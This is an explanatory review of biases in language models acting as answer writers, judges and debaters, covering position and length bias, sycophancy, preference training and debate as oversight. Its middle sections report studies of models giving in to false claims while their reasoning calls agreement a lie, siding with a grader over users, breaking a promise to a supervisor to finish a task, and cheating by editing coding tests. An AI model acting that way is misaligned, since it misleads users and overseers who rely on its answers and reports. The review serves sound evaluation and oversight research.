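# Systematic biases of language models as answer generators, judges and debaters

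## How one model can write answers, judge them and debate them

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. It writes by picking one token after another. Instructions are also text, so changing the prompt can give the same model a different role. Three roles are common in AI research. A generator writes an answer to a prompt. A judge, which can also be a person, scores an answer, picks the better of two, or decides a debate. A debater argues for one answer against an opponent to convince a judge.

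Language models became common as judges because human judges are slow and expensive. Researchers now use their verdicts to rank models and to train new ones, so a systematic error in judging can have effects far beyond the original evaluation.

### One question in three roles

Suppose someone asks a model twice why an egg takes longer to boil on a high mountain. The two answers differ because the program running the model picks tokens partly at random. Answer A, which is correct, is a single sentence explaining that air pressure is lower up there, so water boils at a lower temperature and the egg cooks in cooler water. Answer B is a tidy list of three points that wrongly attributes the longer time to the cold mountain air. In a second prompt, the person gives the same model the question and both answers and asks which is better, which makes the model a judge. In a third, the person makes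 the model a debater by telling it to defend B against a copy of itself that defends A.

A model's skill in one role may not carry over to another, even though only the prompt changes. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, an early systematic study of model judges, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders. In 14 of the 20 trials, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct. One of the problems was elementary, and GPT-4 solved it when asked separately, but the wrong answers in the prompt misled it when it was judging. Telling the judge to reason step by step cut the failures to 6, and putting a reference solution in the prompt cut them to 3.

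### Scores, pairs and probabilities

Pairwise judging means showing a judge two answers and asking which is better. Single-answer scoring means showing it one answer and asking for a mark, such as a number from 1 to 10 or "correct" or "incorrect". Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that pairwise judging yields a win rate, whereas single-answer scoring yields an estimate of how often a model is right.

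Pairwise comparison becomes impractical with many models because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Single scores avoid this problem, but Zheng and colleagues warn that they can miss small differences between two answers and are likely to shift more when the judge is replaced. The two formats can also disagree. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), notes that an answer with a score of 5 can lose a direct comparison to one with a score of 4. Pairwise verdicts can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

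A written verdict hides how close the decision was. Where the operator can see the model's token probabilities, a finer reading is possible. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ended the judge's prompt at the point where the verdict belongs and compared the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2". If the model puts 0.54 on "1" and 0.36 on "2", with the rest on irrelevant tokens, rescaling the two so that they sum to one gives 0.6 for the first answer and 0.4 for the second. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) applies the same idea to yes-or-no verdicts, adding up all the tokens that can express each verdict:

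$$P(\text{YES}) = \frac{\text{total probability of the YES tokens}}{\text{total probability of the YES tokens} + \text{total probability of the NO tokens}}$$

Lee and colleagues calculated a judge's score on a scale from 1 to 10 by multiplying each mark by its probability and adding the results, so a judge split evenly between 7 and 8 gives 7.5.

They also ran every pair twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and averaged the results. This is called an order swap. In the egg example, a judge might give A a probability of 0.6 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. The average is 0.45, so B wins.

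Token probabilities become less informative when the judge writes out its reasoning first. In the judges that *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines, the written reasoning determines the verdict before the judge generates the verdict token, so a probability near 1 for that token doesn't measure how close the decision was.

### From preferences to training

Developers also train models on verdicts about which of two answers is better. This is called preference alignment. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as one part of today's post-training, alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The classic recipe, described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), starts from a model that already follows instructions. The developer samples two of its answers to each of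 many prompts, and labellers mark the one they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model, a second network that turns any prompt and answer into a single number.

What connects the numbers to the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the rewards of two answers, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big),$$

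where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference counts. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all pairs. If A leads by one point and the labeller chose A, the pair adds 0.31 to this loss. If the labeller chose B, it adds 1.31, and the fit moves towards whatever sets B apart. One careless label does little. But if labellers regularly pick the tidy list over the correct sentence, the best-fitting reward model is one that pays for tidy lists.

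In the last step, the generator writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the generator close to how it behaved before this step, because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. Under the penalised objective, the best possible generator $\pi$ and the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ together determine the reward of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

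$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Both answers in a pair share the prompt, so the last term cancels when Bradley-Terry takes the difference. The developer can therefore train the generator on the pairs directly, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats the match between this shortcut and the longer route as conditional on an implicit assumption, so the two need not always end in the same place.

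A model can replace the person at the labelling step. Its judgments are called AI feedback, which Lee and colleagues say was first used in reinforcement learning in the 2022 work on Constitutional AI by Bai and others. A model can also replace the reward model and score each new answer during training. The formulas are the same whether a person or a model made the choice, so a model judge's biases enter the reward just as a human labeller's would.

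### Debate and consultancy

All of this assumes a judge who can tell the better answer from the worse. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker judge supervise a more capable model, and debate is one of the oldest proposals. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and each model is rewarded in training only for winning.

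The proposal depends on the premise that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". For example, a judge who knows no physics might hear that an egg cooks more slowly at altitude because the air is cold. The opponent can reply that a thermometer in the boiling pot would read about 90 °C at 3,000 metres, which reduces the dispute to one fact that anybody can check without learning thermodynamics. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice who cannot tell whether a professional's move was good can watch two professionals play on from it and count the score. The full case for a move is a huge tree of possible replies, but one path through it, with strong players on both sides, is evidence about the whole tree.

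Irving and colleagues support the intuition with an analogy to complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. A judge limited to quick computations can settle only problems in the class P alone. With one powerful adviser who supplies a solution to check, the judge can settle problems in NP. With two advisers debating optimally, the judge can settle problems in PSPACE, a class thought to be far larger. Whether the premise holds in a given setting is an empirical matter. Irving and colleagues ran their own test on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image, and two debaters with opposing claims took turns revealing them. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with debate. Its accuracy with debate fell to 74.4% when the rules no longer required the dishonest debater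 to commit to one false digit in advance.

Irving and colleagues also worried that people may believe whatever they want to hear, in which case no rebuttal helps. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses another difficulty, the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater builds a case containing a flaw that the opponent cannot locate any better than by guessing.

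*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) established consultancy as the usual baseline for debate experiments. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, and the judge may question it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran every consultancy twice, once for the correct answer and once for the wrong one, so that a judge who simply trusted the consultant would be right half the time. They also assigned each debater an answer. In the original debate proposal, both models may choose the same answer and neither has to lie, whereas a debater assigned the wrong answer must defend it as well as it can. Assigning sides makes it possible to measure how often the wrong answer wins, but it does not show whether trained debaters would choose honesty on their own.

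### Bias and noise

A judge can be wrong without being biased. If two generators' answers are equally good, a fair win rate is 50%. A judge that in effect tosses a coin will usually produce a win rate between 40% and 60% over 100 comparisons, and between 49% and 51% over 10,000. Suppose the judge instead has a small, constant bias and picks the generator with the longer answers 55% of the time. This bias is hard to distinguish from chance over 100 comparisons. Over 10,000, that generator's win rate will usually be between 54% and 56%, so the extra data make a false difference in quality look certain.

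Single-answer scoring behaves the same way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect ones. If a model's true accuracy is $\theta$, the expected share of answers marked correct is

$$0.9\,\theta + 0.3\,(1-\theta) = 0.3 + 0.6\,\theta.$$

A model that is right half the time appears to be right 60% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 84% of the time. More test questions reduce the uncertainty around the 60% figure but don't close the gap between 60% and 50%. Anyone who knows the judge's two error rates can calculate the true accuracy from the apparent one, and a sample of answers with human labels provides estimates of those rates. This correction relies on the rates staying the same. In Fiedler's test on biology questions,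 the judge Mistral Large separated right from wrong answers moderately well when Qwen 2.5 had written them and barely better than chance when Gemma 3 had. Error rates measured on one model's answers would have distorted the correction for the other's.

Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority vote does not help much either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested this with a small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky answer pairs. A single run agreed with the correct label 46.3% of the time, a majority vote over three runs 47.5%, and one over five runs 48.2%. Independent errors would have partly cancelled out, but the errors in repeated runs had a correlation above 0.94 for the Qwen3 judges.

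On the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the better-looking answer is the worse one, *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) reports that 50 judges had an average accuracy of 48.3%, which fell to 45.6% after the order of the answers was swapped. Both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, which is a sign of bias. Position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the order, had partly masked a bias towards length. A small classifier trained on the judges' internal activations picked the right answer 84.6% of the time, and 68.6% after length and other surface cues were removed, so the judges were not simply incapable.

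### Four yardsticks for bias

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) defines a bias as miscalibration on an identifiable group of answers, such as long ones or those from the judge's own model family. A judge is miscalibrated on a group if its stated probabilities do not match how often it is right about those answers. The definition does not specify what counts as right, and researchers use four different standards.

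Known correct answers are the most reliable standard for checking a judge's verdicts. Khan and colleagues used reading-comprehension questions whose answers human annotators had agreed on, so every verdict was either right or wrong. Such questions are scarce outside tests, and scalable oversight is meant for cases where nobody knows the correct answer.

Open-ended requests, such as a travel blog post, have no answer key, so a model's judgments are commonly compared with human verdicts. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. This comparison cannot reveal biases that the model shares with the human labellers, such as an equal preference for long answers.

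Comparing a judge with other judges takes even less work. If one judge rates a model's answers well above what the rest of a panel gives them, that judge's ratings are suspect. But the whole panel can make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues combined votes from judges in different model families, and this still helped less than it would have if the judges' errors had been independent.

The remaining way to test a judge for bias doesn't require a correct answer. Researchers change one irrelevant feature of the text and check whether the judge's verdict changes. To test for position bias, they swap the order of the answers. To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took answers that contained a numbered list and added a paraphrase of the list before it. This made the answers longer without adding information, so a judge that preferred the longer version was wrong, however good the original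 was. Changing only one feature is difficult, however. Zheng and colleagues could not determine whether judges favour their own writing, partly because it is hard to reword an answer in another model's style without also making it better or worse.

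## Answers that agree with the person or program scoring them

A generator is sycophantic when it shifts an answer towards what the listener or scorer seems to favour, at the expense of accuracy. A common explanation is that people like to hear that they are right, so preference training rewards generators for agreeing with them. Experiments since 2023 support part of this explanation, but they also show generators agreeing with users before any preference training.

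### The 2023 experiments

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question and added "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 the worst affected. Assistants also gave more positive feedback on an argument when the user claimed to like it, and more negative feedback when the user claimed to dislike it.

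In another test, the user replies to the assistant's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Assistants sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one even when they had stated high confidence in it.

To see whether the scorers were responsible, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a collection of human preferences published by Anthropic. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature contributed to the human choice:

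$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in reward written as a sum over features. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of the choice. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6%. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

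In a more direct test on 266 misconceptions, the reward model behind Claude 2 preferred a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually won, but it lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Crowd workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so their mistakes probably came more from failing to recognize that a persuasive argument was wrong than from enjoying flattery.

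### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

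OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of ChatGPT users. An extra signal can change which answer scores higher if its weight is large enough. Suppose a frank answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the main signal and two points lower on the click signal. If the main signal has a weight of 0.9 and the click signal 0.1, the frank answer leads by 0.7 points overall, but with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2.

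OpenAI's early assessment was that the update had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and the company suspected that the changes had together caused the problem. The episode fits the view that the scorer causes sycophancy, but does not isolate the effect of the clicks.

The update had done well in OpenAI's routine tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because these users liked it, and the clicks in the new reward signal came from the same kind of judge. The company later called the release the wrong decision and promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics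 looked good. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, it admitted to focusing "too much on short-term feedback". For GPT-5, OpenAI documented a reward signal aimed specifically at sycophancy, according to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026).

### Sycophancy in current models

Newer models still agree with users who are wrong. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Wang and others in which simply stating a wrong belief led models from seven families to agree with it 63.7% of the time on average.

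*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models give in to a user who persists. Claude Sonnet 5 played a user convinced of a falsehood and wrote a fresh objection to each reply, for up to 25 turns. Sonnet 5 also judged the conversations and recorded a collapse only when the model under test asserted the false claim as a general truth. A human annotator agreed with 88 of 100 sampled verdicts. The table gives the share of conversations that ended in collapse, for 100 questions built on a false factual premise and 100 built on a stereotype.

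| Model | False premise, within 5 turns | False premise, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 20% |

The false-premise figures include two to eight questions per model where the first reply already failed to take the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 judged its own replies, so its row is the least reliable.

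In most of these collapses, the model had the correct information. When Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro gave way on a false premise, the correct fact still appeared in their written reasoning 83% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude Sonnet 5. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that traffic lights detect the metal in cars. On turn 12 it agreed with the user that the lights weigh the cars, even though it had written in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie.

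Changing an answer under pressure can also be right. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, separated the effect of pushback from ordinary inconsistency. They showed eleven frontier models a question, an earlier answer and one line of pushback, then repeated the run without that line. The effect of the pushback is the difference between the two rates of changed answers. Across roughly 760,000 runs, how the models ranked on this measure depended heavily on the wording of the pushback. On moral questions, a fairly confident opposing opinion made GPT-5 mini change its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often, while a mild challenge added only 4.7 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opinion added 13.1 points and the challenge 21.7.

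Arithmetic questions have right answers, so they showed which changes of answer were improvements. Under pushback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation and gave up wrong answers far more readily than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, faced with an opposing opinion, gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. A single sycophancy score would count both behaviors as giving way. Huang and Zhang ran nine of the eleven models with little or no reasoning before the answer, so they may behave differently with reasoning switched on.

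Information about the user can make a model more likely to agree when it shouldn't, even if the user never pushes back. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 messages for fictional users and counted agreement as a failure only where the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the failure rate in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 6.97 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference.

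### Models that follow the grader

During reinforcement learning, a model's reward comes from a grader, often an automatic one, so the model might try to satisfy the grader and not just the user. When the same answer would satisfy both, a model trying to satisfy the grader behaves exactly like one trying to satisfy the user. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about the grader and about the user.

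The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, generated thousands of fictional news articles, memos and textbooks, and fine-tuned two copies of a model on them. One copy learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then wrote code. If $R$ is the share of programs that use list comprehensions, the measure is

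$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader for, users against}) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader against, users for}),$$

where $\operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A positive $\Delta$ means that the model sides with the grader. The documents have to put the two in conflict, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users share it.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run without safety training. They used three choices of coding style and 14 coding tests. On average, later versions sided more with the grader, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The gap changed comparatively little during training when the documents set two of these other parties against each other, so later versions were not simply better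 at absorbing whatever the documents claimed.

In a further test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. In one condition, the documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, they claimed that the grader rewards honesty and that the leadership wants the task finished. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time in the first condition and 9% in the second, compared with 40% and 24% for an early version. The odds of a broken promise were thus about twice as high in the first condition as in the second for the early version, and 68 times as high for the late one.

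The measure was also higher for models known to game their graders. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that learned to cheat on coding tests by editing them. On short Python tasks, its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The evidence that this shift grows during training is more limited, because it comes from one run of one model family and the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main coding tests.

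### What an unbiased scorer would change

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the evidence against preference signals as mostly observational. Human scorers tend to favour agreement, but to varying degrees. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in hh-rlhf, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of this preference occurred where agreement was appropriate. But when users made wrong moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

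Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 answers to each misconception, and let a scorer pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A simulated ideal scorer, which always preferred a truthful answer, picked a sycophantic one about 25% of the time. The ideal scorer can fail only when none of the answers is truthful, so the remaining 25% were due to the model that wrote the answers. The split would differ for an ordinary assistant that hadn't been instructed to be sycophantic.

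Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a much smaller effect of the scorer when they trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the verdicts of a model judge. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge reward agreement. After 1,000 training steps, models trained with judges told to prize these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 37.9% with a neutral judge and 36.9% with judges told to prize the opposite. The gap was still growing when training stopped, but most of the inappropriate agreement occurred regardless of the judge.

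Much of this sycophancy may arise before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. After fine-tuning on example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. Human preferences could still have influenced the models indirectly, because many of the example answers came from models that had gone through preference training.

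Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that different sycophantic behaviours originate at different stages of training. Every base model (a model before any fine-tuning) they tested already deferred to claims in the prompt. Base models largely did not drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with further training showed this behaviour. Yang, Zehr and colleagues, by contrast, found that base models often abandoned correct answers under pushback. Their benchmark for this behaviour has no comparison run without pushback, so it may have counted ordinary inconsistency as sycophancy.

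Even if the scorer were unbiased, a model's behavior would still depend on what it believes the grader rewards. When the late version of o3 believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise 9% of the time, compared with 24% for the early version. A scorer that reliably rewarded honesty could therefore make such a model look very honest in tests. Højmark and colleagues warn that this honesty might not last when the model believes that nobody is grading it or that the grader wants something else.

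## Judges that favour the first or second answer

In pairwise judging, the order of the two answers in the prompt can decide the verdict by itself. Judges from 2023 mostly favoured the first answer. Many current judges favour the second, and a few of the strongest show almost no preference for either position on a standard test. Judging each pair in both orders removes most of the effect from average results, but it takes twice the compute and does not make a judge's verdicts correct.

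### The MT-Bench study

Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench from 80 two-part questions in eight categories, such as writing, mathematics and coding. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers, casting about 3,000 votes. On the first part of the questions, GPT-4's verdict on a pair of answers matched a person's 85% of the time, while two people matched each other 81% of the time.

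The comparison favours GPT-4 more than it appears to. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders and treated contradictory verdicts as ties. The 85% agreement figure leaves out ties, so it excludes the cases in which the order decided the verdict. With ties included, GPT-4 matched people 66% of the time and people matched each other 63% of the time. Agreement among people is also a low standard for a judge to meet. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three voters.

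To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, which gave pairs of answers of similar quality. They then showed each pair to three judges in both orders. The remaining cases in the table are outputs in the wrong format.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
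| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

The prompt already included a warning to avoid position bias. A shorter prompt without that warning lowered GPT-4's consistency only slightly, to 62.5%. Renaming the two assistants raised Claude-v1's consistency to 56.2% and made it favour the second answer instead of the first, so it had partly been favouring the label "Assistant A". Adding three sample judgments to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5% but made GPT-3.5 favour the second answer instead of the first.

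### Stability, consistency and fairness

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied position bias in 15 judges on 22 tasks. Eight tasks are the MT-Bench categories, and the other 14 are criteria for software designs from the DevBench benchmark. The judges compared answers from about 40 models with a fixed baseline answer, in both orders. Each judge made 7,040 judgments, for a total of over 150,000 when seven more open models, tested as judges in an appendix, are included.

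A changed verdict after a swap could be mere randomness, so Shi and colleagues first measured how often a judge repeats itself when nothing changes. For query $j$, let $n_j$ be the number of identical runs and $C_k^j$ the number that ended in choice $k$. Repetition stability is the average share of the most common choice:

$$RS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\max_k C_k^j}{n_j}$$

Three runs that end in A, A and B give a value of 2/3. Position consistency is the share of the $n$ swapped pairs in which the same answer wins both times:

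$$PC = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\text{same winner in both orders}]$$

Preference fairness measures the direction of the inconsistent verdicts. Let $p$ be the number of pairs in which the judge favours whichever answer comes first, and $r$ the number in which it favours whichever comes second. Shi and colleagues weight each count by its share of the inconsistent pairs:

$$PF_{\text{raw}} = r\cdot\frac{r}{p+r} - p\cdot\frac{p}{p+r} = \frac{r^2-p^2}{p+r} = r-p$$

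The weights cancel, leaving a difference of counts. Rescaling makes the score −1 for a judge that always picks the first answer and +1 for one that always picks the second, so in effect $PF = (r-p)/n$. If a judge is consistent on 80 of 100 pairs, picks the first answer both times on 15 and picks the second both times on 5, its position consistency is 0.80 and its preference fairness is −0.10.

| Judge | RS, MT-Bench | PC, MT-Bench | PF, MT-Bench | PC, DevBench | PF, DevBench |
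|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

Randomness explains little of the change in verdicts when the answers are swapped. GPT-4 gave its most common verdict in 97% of identical runs, yet it changed the winner in 18% of MT-Bench pairs when their order was swapped. These changes favoured the first and second answers about equally, so GPT-4 had almost no average preference for either position, even though the order decided many individual verdicts. Claude 3 Haiku changed the winner in 77% of DevBench pairs, nearly always towards the second answer, but was far more balanced on MT-Bench. A judge's position bias on one task is therefore a poor guide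 to its bias on another. In a regression, the judge, the task and the difference in quality between the answers all helped to predict position bias, while answer length hardly mattered.

### Why close answers suffer most

Shi and colleagues measured the quality gap between two models by how far the win rate was from 50%, and found that judges were least consistent when it was near 50%. The measure itself produces part of this pattern, because it counts each contradictory pair of verdicts as half a win for each model. A judge that contradicted itself on every pair would produce a win rate of exactly 50%, however much the answers differed in quality.

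On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts were more consistent when the two models it compared were further apart in ability. When it compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, 98.8% of its verdicts stayed the same after the order of the answers was swapped. The figure was 67.5% for GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, which are closer in ability. Consistency also varied by subject, at 86% on mathematics and coding but between 36% and 44% on writing, science and the humanities.

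A small model shows why a constant lean does most damage to close pairs. Let $g$ be how much better the first answer is than the second, with a negative value if it is worse. Suppose the judge's log-odds of picking the first answer are this gap plus a lean of 0.8:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{first})}{1-P(\text{first})} = g + 0.8$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model with an added term for order, an extension that *DIAL* (2026) traces to Davidson and Beaver (1977). If the gap between two answers is 0.5 and the order term is 0.8, the log-odds of picking the better answer when it comes first are 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, so it wins 79% of the time. When it comes second, the log-odds of picking the worse answer are −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, so the better one wins only 43% of the time.

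If the two runs are independent, the judge picks the first answer both times with probability 0.79 × 0.57 = 0.45, and the second both times with probability 0.21 × 0.43 = 0.09. Together, about 54% of swapped pairs give contradictory verdicts. The share falls as the gap grows:

| Quality gap | Contradictory pairs, lean of 0.8 | Contradictory pairs, no lean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 47% |
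| 1 | 46% | 39% |
| 2 | 26% | 21% |
| 3 | 12% | 9% |

Most of the contradictions in this example come from independent noise, but real judges are much less noisy. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four small open judges on 100 pairs each, with randomness switched off. Repeating the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed 19 to 47 per judge. In the example, a judge without randomness would pick the first answer whenever the log-odds were above zero. It would contradict itself on every pair with a gap below 0.8 and on no others.

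The right-hand column can also show whether a judge leans towards one position. A judge that favours the better answer with the same probability $q$ in either order contradicts itself with probability $2q(1-q)$, which cannot exceed 50%, so a higher rate suggests a lean. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports contradictions on 55.4% of pairs across four families of open models, and on 78.8% for Gemma. A judge that ignored content would have to pick the first answer with a fixed probability of about 88% to produce Gemma's figure. Llama and Qwen were below 50%, so their contradictions could come from noise or a mild lean.

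### Combining the two verdicts

A judge may give contradictory verdicts when the order of the answers is swapped. Zheng and colleagues counted these as ties, and this rule is still in use. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), for example, applies it to verdicts from GPT-5.1. Other options are to average the two results or to discard contradictory pairs. Zheng and colleagues also suggested judging each pair only once, in a random order. The table applies each method to the example with a gap of 0.5, where a judge that favours neither position would pick the better answer 62% of the time.

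| Method | Result for the better answer | Runs per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two probabilities | 61% | 2 |
| Call contradictions ties | 33% wins, 12% losses, 54% ties | 2 |
| Discard contradictions | Wins 73% of the remaining 46% of pairs | 2 |
| Run once in random order | Wins 61% on average | 1 |

Averaging the probabilities from the two orders comes close to the unbiased figure, and averaging the log-odds instead would reach it exactly, because (1.3 − 0.3)/2 = 0.5. Both methods require access to the judge's probabilities. Counting a tie as half a win gives the same 61%, but tied pairs get no label. Randomising the order needs only one judgement per pair and works for a win rate over many pairs, but each verdict still has the full bias.

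Discarding pairs whose verdict changes when the answers are swapped exaggerates the difference between the answers. A pair is kept only if the same answer wins both runs, so the odds from the two runs multiply. This cancels the position bias but doubles the gap between the answers in log-odds, for example from 0.5 to 1. The remaining pairs are also easier to judge than average. In *Who Judges Matters*, a measure of how much judges favoured their own model family roughly tripled when only consistent pairs were counted. Some of that increase may reflect a real preference that position bias had hidden, but discarding inconsistent pairs would produce an increase anyway.

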